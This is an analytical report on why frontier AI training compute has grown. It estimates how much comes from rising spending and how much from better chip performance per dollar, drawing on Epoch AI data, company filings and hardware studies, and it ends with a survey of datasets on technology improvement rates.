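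Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing support the 4× figure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a compute bill of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, a 3.8-fold rise. An amended filing added the third quarter, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. Those numbers imply a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion and a third quarter of about $9.8 billion, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Third-quarter spending was therefore about 4.8 times that of a year earlier, so spending growth was speeding up. There is less public evidence for OpenAI. Epoch AI cited reports in 2025 that the company's cloud compute bill would exceed $15 billion that year, about three times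 its 2024 spending.

These budgets cover serving customers, experiments and everything else that uses a chip. They are connected to the cost of a training run like this:

Average cost of a final run = compute budget × share spent on research and development × share of that spent on final runs ÷ number of final runs

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. This spending grew 4.9-fold, while its total compute spending grew 3.8-fold.

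Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to the final runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later, and got 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

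The cost estimates divide a model's FLOP by the speed its chips probably achieved, then multiply by a rental price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁴ FLOP on the assumed Nvidia H800 chips takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. The final runs' shares of spending are uncertain because many of the inputs are guesses. A single MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to 12.2%. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

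All three shares imply that total research compute cost at least four times as much as the final runs, and about ten times as much at OpenAI. These multiples are at or above the top of the 1.2–4× range that Cottier and colleagues used for the compute behind a single model, but Denain and Wu also count basic research and unreleased models.

Because of these differences, cost per run is the better series to compare with training compute, since both describe a single run. A company's budget can grow quickly while its largest run doesn't. OpenAI's compute bill reportedly tripled in 2025, but GPT-5, released that year, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier.

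## The growth in computation bought per dollar of hardware

Spending on the most expensive training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.5 to 3 a year. The computing speed that a dollar of chips buys has grown much more slowly, with estimates ranging from about 30% to about 50% a year. Most of that range comes from differences in how researchers define a chip's speed and its price.

### Measuring speed and price

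Nearly all the estimates use peak speed, the figure on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Peak speed is a reliable guide to growth only if utilisation stays the same from one generation of chips to the next, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of these chips doubled every 1.43 years between 2007 and 2025, while the size and bandwidth of their memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A chip that can calculate faster than its memory can supply data is idle more of the time, which lowers its utilisation.

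Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports, however, that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running finished models to carry out long tasks) recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, newer hardware does more useful inference per unit of peak speed, though the index doesn't cover training.

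The format of the numbers matters more. Because chips run faster on shorter numbers, a researcher can either compare all chips in one format or adjust for length. The usual adjustment is Total Processing Performance (TPP), which US export rules also use:

TPP = peak operations per second × bits per number

A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second have the same total processing performance (TPP). If a chip supports several formats, the export rules count the one with the highest TPP.

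Prices are less certain than speeds, because large buyers negotiate in private. Epoch AI lists the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024, at a release price of $34,000. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites reported prices from $20,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company sold four million chips of that generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Using $25,000 instead of $34,000 raises the H100's price-performance by 36%.

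Adjusting for inflation also raises the growth rate, because it makes older chips more expensive in today's money. The choice of price index is partly a matter of judgement. For an older estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-chip server by eight and adjusted it with a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses consumer prices because they reflect what else the money could have bought. Researchers should treat hardware prices and spending the same way, because combining an inflation-adjusted hardware rate with unadjusted spending growth would overstate the growth in compute by the rate of inflation.

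### The average chip sold from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's latest estimate covers what buyers actually bought. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided by what they cost:

Performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The totals cover 24 kinds of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Dividing total performance by total cost weights each chip by its share of spending. In the first quarter of 2023, for example, buyers spent $0.76 billion on Nvidia's A100, $1.83 billion on the H100 and $1.19 billion on other chips. These provided 0.63, 0.80 and 1.28 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, respectively, for a weighted average of 0.92.

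The average rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar over the period. A line fitted to the logarithms gives growth of 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

The same calculation for other quarters shows that the computation bought per dollar of hardware grew by an average of 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

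| Quarter | Spending on chips (2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | $3.8 billion | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | $26.9 billion | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | $38.5 billion | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | $42.9 billion | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | $60.1 billion | 79% | 2.32 |

The average rose 2.5-fold over the two and three-quarter years from the first quarter to the last, which is only 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the data are flat, then climb, then begin to level off, with a rise of just 2–3% in the final quarter. The series contains one large change of hardware generation, and resampling twelve quarters can't show how large the next one will be. So the 36–66% interval is probably too narrow as a guide to the long-run rate.

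Part of the flat stretch came from export controls. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within US limits, and the chip delivered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for 10% of spending in the second quarter of 2024. Without it, average performance per dollar rose by about 12% a year up to that point instead of 5–6%. Developers in the United States had no reason to buy the H20, so their hardware improved somewhat more evenly than the averages suggest.

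### Margins and Google's and Amazon's chips

In Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times. Nvidia's two main Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, offered 1.8 and 2.3 times.

Much of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts different kinds of prices for different chips. For Nvidia's chips, it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for those it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. You et al. estimate that a TPU v6e costs $1,600–1,900 to make and that Google pays Broadcom, which handles production, about $4,100. About 60% of that price is gross margin, the amount left after the cost of making the chip. They also cite an estimate that Trainium2 costs Amazon about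 $4,000.

Nvidia's B200, the single-chip version of the GB200, costs about $6,400 to make. You et al. calculate that a margin of 75–80% would put its price at $25,000–32,000, and Nvidia's customers seem to pay at least that. If both chips are priced at production cost, the TPU's lead over the B200 shrinks from more than threefold to about 1.5-fold. An outside buyer would not get a TPU at Google's price, so mainly Google has this advantage.

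These cheap chips make the average higher, but they don't explain its growth. The average for Nvidia's four main products (the A100, H100, GB200 and GB300) rose 2.8-fold over the same period, slightly more than the average for all chips.

Margins are large enough to affect the trend, though. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from four leading designers cost about $53 billion in 2025 and, from sales data, that buyers spent about $196 billion on chips that year. The two figures don't cover quite the same designers, but they suggest that buyers paid well over three times what the parts cost. If Nvidia cut its margin from 75% to 60%, its prices would fall from 4 to 2.5 times cost, and price-performance would rise by 60% with no improvement in the hardware. Similarly, a rising margin would hide real hardware progress.

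### The 4-bit format in the newest chips

Epoch AI's result also depends on one number format. Moving to shorter numbers normally leaves TPP unchanged, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note an exception in the B300, the chip in the GB300. It does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second but 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations, 3.1 times as many, so its TPP is 36,000 in the 8-bit format and 56,000 in the 4-bit format.

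Epoch AI's figures for the GB300 match the higher number. At a price of about $43,000, a chip with 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar must be about 3.9 times as powerful as an H100, which is what the 4-bit speed implies. The 8-bit speed implies about 2.5 times. Counted in the 8-bit format, the GB300 has 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar, which is worse than the GB200's 1.8. (Buyers also pay for the GB300's extra memory, which TPP ignores.)

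Refitting the quarterly averages with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. Nvidia introduced its own 4-bit format to run finished models efficiently, so the lower figure seems safer for training runs, at least until developers commonly train in 4 bits.

Errors in the prices could also mean that growth was faster than the series shows. The model that You and colleagues built from Nvidia's revenue implies sales of 2.5 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, but Huang's figures imply three million. They give several possible reasons, including that their Blackwell prices are too high. If that is the main reason, Blackwell's price-performance is up to 18% better than the series shows. The series also holds every chip's price constant except the H100's, so it misses later discounts on the others. Those discounts could matter, because the H100's performance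 per dollar improved by 25% between early 2023 and the end of 2025 as its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the real cost further.

### Speed per chip and speed per dollar

Chip makers usually advertise gains in speed per chip, which are much larger than gains in speed per dollar because the chips have also become more expensive. Epoch AI compares the GB300, which went on sale in 2025, with Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years:

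- Performance per chip: 200^(1/9) ≈ 1.80, or 80% a year
- Price per chip: 5.5^(1/9) ≈ 1.21, or 21% a year
- Performance per dollar: 37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49, or 49% a year

Using the 80% figure as the hardware's contribution would count higher chip prices as technical progress. A developer who replaces ten old chips with two new ones that each cost five times as much spends the same amount.

The nine-year rate happens to equal the 2023–2025 rate, but it depends just as much on the number format. The P100's best format for AI was 16-bit, in which it could do 19 trillion operations a second. Raising Del Sozzo and colleagues' speeds for the B300 by 10%, because Nvidia rates the GB300 that much higher, gives four possible comparisons.

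| How the chips are compared | Speed ratio | Ratio per dollar | Growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations on both | 130 | 24 | 42% a year |
| Operations multiplied by bits (TPP) | 200 | 37 | 49% a year |
| 16-bit on the P100, 8-bit on the GB300 | 260 | 47 | 53% a year |
| 16-bit on the P100, 4-bit on the GB300 | 810 | 147 | 74% a year |

Estimates of training compute don't adjust for number format, so a switch to shorter numbers appears as growth in compute. This gain can't continue for long. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

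The same overview mixes different growth rates. It says that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which over six years is 60% a year, but also that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, or 32% a year. The 17-fold figure matches a comparison of the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed, so the change of number format probably explains much of the difference between the two rates.

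### Longer trends in Nvidia's chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid some of these problems by studying a single product line over a long period. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, fitted an exponential trend to each measure, and found launch prices for 68 of the chips.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | 62% | 1.43 years |
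| Speed, 32-bit | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Speed per dollar, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Speed per dollar, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |

Memory size per dollar grew by only 9% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar by 8%. For work limited by memory, the hardware a dollar buys has therefore improved far more slowly than its computing speed.

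The speed of the fastest chip of each year grew by 69% a year, faster than for the whole range, but its price rose by 23% a year. Its 16-bit speed per dollar therefore grew by about 38% a year, a little more slowly than the 41% for all the chips.

These rates use launch prices without adjusting for inflation, so real rates would be a few percentage points higher. They also include some one-off gains. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the trend uses 32-bit speeds for earlier chips and includes the gain from switching to 16-bit. It also includes the gain from tensor cores, units specialised for the matrix multiplications AI relies on, which Nvidia added for 16-bit work in 2017 and 32-bit work in 2020.

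Nvidia's preferred trend, often called Huang's law, is far steeper. It compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the P100 in 2016 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on the B200 in 2024, a thousandfold increase in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this mixes number formats. The 2024 figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that skips some of the zeros in the data and doubles the advertised speed when the data suit it. The trend also measures speed per chip, so it leaves out the rise in chip prices.

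Epoch AI's earlier work gave lower rates than Del Sozzo and colleagues found. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives that rate for leading chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap to Epoch AI's broader sample of about 170 devices, including some that few developers use, and to its tracking of ordinary processing cores separately from tensor cores. The two sources nearly agree on growth in 32-bit speed per dollar, at 31% and 30% a year.

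The cost estimates in the previous section assume that chips lose value at 38% a year. Epoch AI's 2023 study *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a similar rate, with the speed per dollar of GPUs used for machine learning growing 39% a year, or doubling every 2.1 years. The rates for Nvidia's whole range (41%), its fastest chips (38%), and recent sales with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed (40%) are also close. About 40% a year is therefore the best-supported rate when the number format stays roughly fixed. The 49% figure is plausible if developers can use the 4-bit format, and 30% is a reasonable lower figure.

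### Memory shortages and prices in 2026

Epoch AI's dashboard still showed growth of 49% a year in November 2026, but the sales data behind it stop at the end of 2025. Of the several developments since then, some could raise the rate and others could lower it.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package next to the processor, is the clearest upward pressure on prices. This memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI says it was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. That December, a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant of his 25 years in the industry. The memory usually costs $10–20 per gigabyte, according to You et al. At $15, the 270 gigabytes in a B300 cost about $4,000, roughly a tenth of the price of a GB300.

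If the price of this memory doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra $4,000, the chip's performance per dollar would fall by about 9%. If Nvidia instead kept a 75% margin on the extra cost, the chip's price would rise by about $16,000 and its performance per dollar would fall by 27%. With performance per dollar growing 49% a year, the larger drop would cancel almost ten months of progress. A seller's pricing decision can therefore affect performance per dollar more than the cost increase behind it.

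Chip rental prices can move separately from purchase prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that scarcity will raise the price of access to the most capable models. If that scarcity also raises chip rental prices, a developer that rents could get fewer FLOP per dollar even as new chips offer more speed per dollar of purchase price.

At the prices Google pays, a shift towards its own chips, called TPUs, would instead raise the average performance per dollar of all chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was thus about 20% more powerful. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers, and the gain will be smaller if those buyers pay a price closer to Nvidia's.

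## Dividing compute growth between money and hardware

Frontier training compute has grown about 4–5× a year, spending on the largest runs about 2.4–3.5×, and chip speed per dollar about 1.3–1.5×. Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar should equal compute. Some pairs of estimates come close to this, but others are far off.

### The log share

The log share of a factor is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor:

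Log share = ln(growth of one factor) ÷ ln(growth of the total)

In the earlier example, a hypothetical developer's budget grows 3× in a year and its FLOP per dollar grows 1.4×, so its compute grows 4.2×. In natural logs, the budget's share of that growth is 1.099 ÷ 1.435, or 77%, and the hardware's is 0.336 ÷ 1.435, or 23%. The developer's compute doubles about 2.1 times a year, with 1.6 of those doublings coming from the bigger budget and 0.5 from better chips.

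Ordinary percentages would give a different answer for every length of time. Suppose the same growth continues for five years, and we divide the total in proportion to the percentage increases:

| Years | Increase in budget | Increase in FLOP per dollar | Budget's share, from percentages | Budget's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% | 40% | 83% | 77% |
| 2 | 800% | 96% | 89% | 77% |
| 5 | 24,200% | 438% | 98% | 77% |

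The developer's behaviour is the same in every row. The budget's share rises only because the budget grows faster and so compounds more. The log share stays the same because the logarithm of each factor's growth increases in proportion to time.

A log share divides up the growth that occurred, though, and doesn't show what would have happened if chips had stopped improving. Developers might then have spent less, or more.

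### Number of chips, running time and chip speed

Epoch AI used log shares to divide compute growth among its physical causes. It took the 63 models since 2018 that were among the top ten by training compute at release, excluding any made by further training an existing model. For each model it recorded, where possible, the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Chip speed depends on the number format, so when a developer hadn't disclosed the format, Epoch AI assumed the most likely one, usually 16-bit. It then fitted an exponential trend to each factor and repeated the fits on 500 random resamplings of the models.

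| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Running time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.6× a year, not 4.17×. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. A developer may disclose which chips it used but not how many, or how many but not for how long, so each trend comes from a somewhat different set of models. If every model had all three numbers, the gap would disappear, because the slopes of fitted lines add up exactly when the lines use the same data points. Epoch AI checked this by multiplying the three numbers for each model that had all of them. The product grew 4.27× a year, which is statistically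 indistinguishable from 4.17×.

The missing data still affect the shares. Epoch AI divides each logarithm by the sum of the three, so the shares always total 100%. Dividing by the logarithm of 4.17 instead gives 37% for the number of chips, 30% for running time and 24% for speed, and leaves 9% unexplained.

Rising utilisation could account for most of that 9%. Among the 22 models with an estimate, utilisation rose 1.1× a year, which would contribute 7% of compute growth, but the 90% interval runs from no growth to 1.2×. Epoch AI left it out of the main analysis. Missing data better explains the discrepancy, since the models with complete records show 4.27× growth without counting utilisation.

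The choice of models affects the estimate for the number of chips more than the estimates for the other factors. The number of chips accounts for about 40% of compute growth among the top ten models and 48% among the top five. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the estimated growth in speed per chip to 1.6× a year.

Estimates of how fast training runs are lengthening also vary. Epoch AI found that training time for top-five language models since 2020 grew 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3–1.5×, 38 models). Compute for these models has grown 5× a year, so longer runs account for about 21% of the growth, not a third. Cottier and colleagues used a rate of only 1.2× a year in their check on acquisition costs.

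### Spending and FLOP per dollar

With money, there are only two factors, and dividing the growth in compute by the growth in spending gives the growth in FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's dashboard gives 5× a year for compute and 3.5× for cost:

- Implied growth in FLOP per dollar: 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43×
- Spending's share: ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 = 1.253 ÷ 1.609 = 78%
- Hardware's share: 22%

The implied 1.43× is close to the 1.40× that the price data support best, and fairly close to the dashboard's 1.49×. However, Epoch AI may have derived the 3.5× from the compute trend and a hardware trend, which would make the agreement circular.

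Individual models are a more independent test. Epoch AI's table of compute and cost gives 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for GPT-3, 5.3 × 10¹⁷ for GPT-4 and 1.0 × 10¹⁸ for Grok 4. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, FLOP per dollar grew 1.44× a year, cost 2.9× and compute 4.2×, so spending accounts for 75% of the growth in compute. Epoch AI rounds GPT-3's cost to $2 million. If the true figure is between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, FLOP per dollar grew between 1.36× and 1.50× a year.

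This test isn't fully independent either. The cost model of Cottier and colleagues depreciates chips, so the same chip delivers 1.38× as many FLOP per amortised dollar each year. The model therefore assumes hardware progress at that rate for chips that stay in use, and only the prices of new chips add evidence.

A third approach does not use cost estimates. It assumes that FLOP per dollar grew as fast as measured price-performance, so hardware's share of compute growth is the logarithm of price-performance's annual growth factor divided by the logarithm of compute's. With price-performance growing 1.4× a year, hardware's share is 23% if compute grew 4.2× a year and 21% if it grew 5×. The share ranges from 16%, with the slowest hardware growth (1.3×) and the fastest compute growth (5×), to 29%, with 1.5× and 4×. Spending accounts for the remaining 71–84%, although this remainder also includes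 any gain from higher utilisation.

The same calculation works for the longer trend. Epoch AI says that most of the growth in compute since 2010 comes from increased spending, but doesn't give a percentage. It lists compute growth as 4.4× a year in its page's headline and 4.7× in the table of results. With hardware improving 1.4× a year, spending accounts for 77% of the growth using the lower figure and 78% using the higher one.

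### The older estimates

The best-documented growth rates give a quite different split, with spending accounting for 61% of compute growth and hardware for 39%. Compute for frontier models has grown 4.2× a year since 2018, and Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of training them grew 2.4× a year between 2016 and 2023. Those rates imply that FLOP per dollar grew 1.75× a year.

The implied growth in FLOP per dollar, 1.75× a year, is much faster than the 1.40× in the price data. Over six years, the first rate compounds to a 29-fold improvement and the second to less than eightfold. Sampling error alone could just about account for the difference. The 90% intervals for annual growth are 3.6–4.9× for compute and 2.0–2.9× for cost. If their errors are independent, the implied rate lies between about 1.4× and 2.2×.

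The cost of Google's chips is the most likely reason for the gap. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on TPUs, cost grew 3.0× a year. This implies that FLOP per dollar grew 4.2 ÷ 3.0 = 1.40× a year and that spending accounts for 77% of compute growth. The comparison isn't exact, because the 4.2× growth in compute includes models trained on TPUs, but it removes nearly all of the gap.

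TPUs can distort the cost trend because their estimated cost per chip hardly changes. Cottier and colleagues estimate that every generation cost $5,000–5,500 per chip, while the price of the leading Nvidia chip rose from $5,699 in 2016 to $15,000 in 2020. The fourth TPU generation was about three times as fast as the second. If Google's real costs per chip also rose, the estimate of 2.4× annual cost growth is too low. The estimated cost of a TPU-trained model could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and an error that changed over time would bias the estimated growth rate.

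Several other things could also fill the gap:

- **The AlphaGo systems.** Epoch AI's 4.2× leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but its table of training costs includes them, at $500,000 and $600,000. Those are high costs for 2017, and they make the cost trend flatter. With both systems included, compute grew 3.3× a year, and 3.3 ÷ 2.4 is 1.38×. DeepMind, which built them, belongs to Google, so leaving out TPU-trained models may remove them too. The two corrections probably overlap, and applying both would give only 1.1×.
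- **Number formats.** The 1.38× in the cost model is a 32-bit rate and misses one-off gains from shorter formats. The price list of Cottier and colleagues shows how large these were. The K80 of 2014 did 8 trillion 32-bit operations a second for $5,000, and the A100 of 2020 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations for $15,000. Speed per dollar rose 13-fold, or 1.6× a year.
- **Utilisation.** Growth of 1.1× a year would raise FLOP per dollar by the same factor without any change in chips or prices.

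The last two multiply to 1.75×, which matches the figure we need to explain, partly by luck. So hardware's share may really have been above a quarter in the late 2010s, while developers were moving to 16-bit chips. The gain from that move was mostly over by 2020, which fits the slower 1.44× from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

Many of the apparent conflicts come from combining rates that describe different models. Epoch AI's pages currently give annual growth of 5× for compute and 2.4× for cost, which together imply that FLOP per dollar grows 2.1× a year and that spending accounts for 54% of compute growth. But the 5× covers the top five language models since 2020, and the 2.4× covers the top ten models of every kind since 2016. The opposite mismatch, 4.2× for compute with 3.5× for cost, gives a spending share of 87%. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that budgets have grown around 2–3× a year, which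 implies a spending share anywhere from 48% to 77% if compute grows 4.2× a year.

### Why chip speed and FLOP per dollar are different factors

Faster chips account for 27% of the growth in compute, while improvements in FLOP per dollar account for about 22–25% in the better-matched estimates. The second share is smaller because chips have also become more expensive, and the higher price counts as spending.

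The best evidence on this comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which collected data on large clusters of AI chips. It estimated trends for 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. Its growth rates for speed, number of chips and cost are more comparable than rates from separate studies because they cover the same kind of system over the same years.

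The total speed of these clusters grew 2.5× a year, the number of chips 1.6× and the speed of each chip 1.6×. A physical division therefore gives half of the growth to more chips and half to faster ones. Hardware cost, in constant dollars, grew 1.9× a year:

- Cost per chip, with its share of servers and networking: 1.9 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.19× a year
- Speed per dollar: 2.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.32× a year
- Spending's share: ln 1.9 ÷ ln 2.5 = 70%

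More than a third of the growth in speed per chip came with higher chip prices. Counting that part as spending raises spending's share of compute growth from 50% to 70%.

These cost figures are rough: Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of them to be within a factor of three of the true cost, and their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Comparing single machines can be very misleading. Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, was more than 50 times as fast in 2025 as Summit, a US government supercomputer that led in 2019. It also cost about 35 times as much, which implies that speed per dollar improved by only about 50% in six years. But government buyers often get large discounts, so Summit probably cost less than a company would have paid.

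A cluster's speed doesn't depend on how long a training run lasts, so this division leaves out running time. Pilz and colleagues use growth of 1.4× a year for the length of the largest runs. If runs grew with the clusters, training compute grew 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5× a year, and how we count cost determines what happens to the extra 1.4×:

| Way of counting cost | Growth in spending | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Spending's share |
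|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | 1.9× | 1.8× | 51% |
| Amortised cost | 2.7× | 1.3× | 78% |

The first row credits the hardware with computation that developers got by using it for longer.

Longer runs also help explain why Pilz and colleagues found slower cost growth (1.9×) than Cottier and colleagues (2.4×). Multiplying the 1.9× by the 1.4× growth in running time gives 2.7×, while using the slower 1.2× growth gives 2.3×. Pilz and colleagues also mention the rising cost of research staff, but this can't contribute to the difference because the 2.4× covers only hardware and energy.

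The 3.5× for compute is below the usual 4.2× because it includes government and university systems, which grew more slowly. Pilz and colleagues found that company-owned clusters, measured in whichever number format is fastest, grew 3.0× a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 gives 4.2×. The largest company clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A developer could therefore enlarge its runs for some time without buying a bigger cluster, so data on clusters are only indirect evidence of spending on runs.

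Epoch AI's division of compute growth into physical factors can be translated into money in the same way. More chips and longer runs both raise amortised cost, and together they account for 73% of the growth. Spending's share is therefore 73% if chip prices didn't rise, and higher if they did. If prices rose 1.19× a year, as in the supercomputer data, spending's share is 87%, and FLOP per dollar grew only 1.19× a year. The share is probably between 73% and 87%, because many of the models were trained on TPUs, whose estimated cost was flat.

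In most of these divisions, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute, or slightly more, and hardware accounts for the rest. The main exception is the 61% share, which is the least reliable for recent years because its cost trend is flawed. The ranges below for shares based on two fitted trends are rough and assume that the errors in the two trends are independent.

| Division | Period | Split | Uncertainty |
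|---|---|---|---|
| Physical factors, frontier models | From 2018 | Number of chips 41%, running time 33%, speed per chip 27% | Number of chips reaches 48% for the top five models; utilisation could be 7% |
| The same factors, converted to money | From 2018 | Spending 73–87%, hardware 13–27% | Depends on how much chip prices rose |
| Compute 5×, cost 3.5× | From 2020 | Spending 78%, hardware 22% | Spending 70–90% if compute grew 4–6×; the cost rate may not be independent |
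| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 2020–2025 | Spending 75%, hardware 25% | Two models; rounding of GPT-3's cost alone gives spending 72–79% |
| Compute 4.2×, cost 2.4× | Compute 2018–2024, cost 2016–2023 | Spending 61%, hardware 39% | Spending roughly 45–75%; TPU costs are estimates |
| Compute 4.2×, cost 3.0× without TPUs | Compute 2018–2024, cost 2016–2023 | Spending 77%, hardware 23% | Spending roughly 60–95%; compute rate includes TPU-trained models |
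| Leading AI supercomputers, purchase cost | 2019–2025 | Spending 70%, hardware 30% | Spending roughly 60–80%; leaves out running time |
| Leading AI supercomputers, with longer runs | 2019–2025 | Spending 78%, hardware 22% | Assumes that runs grew with the clusters |
| Measured price-performance of 1.3–1.5×, compute 4–5× | Various | Spending 71–84%, hardware 16–29% | Counts any gain in utilisation as spending |

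## What datasets of technology improvement rates record

The hardware part of the growth in training compute, about 1.4× a year, is an increase in speed per dollar. Researchers who compare technologies collect similar figures, such as the price of solar panels per watt or the energy a battery holds per kilogram. Their datasets differ in what a series must contain to be included, and a few of the series are not ratios to money, weight or space.

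### Cost per unit

The Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and others built at the Santa Fe Institute, holds yearly costs and production figures for products ranging from transistors to beer. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used data on 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. They included every series they could find that had "retained a functional unit over the time period sampled" and gave both the price or cost per unit and the amount produced for at least ten years without a gap. They needed the production figures to test Wright's law, the pattern in which costs fall as cumulative output grows, against other forecasting rules.

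Nagy and colleagues accept that no single number describes a technology's performance. A computer, for example, has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price. They chose the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit as their measure because it works for many different technologies.

For each technology, the database records cost per unit, which measures progress, and total production, which is one possible explanation for that progress. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, but the researchers didn't count that growth as an improvement in the technology.

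*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) takes most of its data from the same database. Farmer and Lafond had 66 series after removing near-duplicates, and kept the 53 whose costs were falling at a statistically significant rate. The 13 excluded series include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose at a continuous rate of 0.13 a year.

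Farmer and Lafond wanted to forecast technologies that improve, so the exclusion suited their purpose. As a sample of all technologies, the 53 series slightly overstate improvement. The median continuous rate differs little, at 0.07 a year for the 53 series and 0.06 for all 66.

The mix of products has a larger effect. Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 series, and the chemical data stop where they do because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. The median thus describes mid-century plastics and industrial chemicals better than it describes technology in general. Only five series have a rate above 0.12: laser diodes (0.36), memory chips (0.45), transistors (0.50), hard drives (0.58) and DNA sequencing (0.84).

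### Output per unit of a limited resource

Koh and Magee, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorted technologies by function instead of by product. Their 2006 paper covered storing, transporting and transforming information, and a 2008 paper covered the same three operations for energy. Lead-acid and lithium batteries both store energy, so they belong on one curve, which can span more than a century and different types of battery. The information series start as early as 1850 and the energy series in the 1880s.

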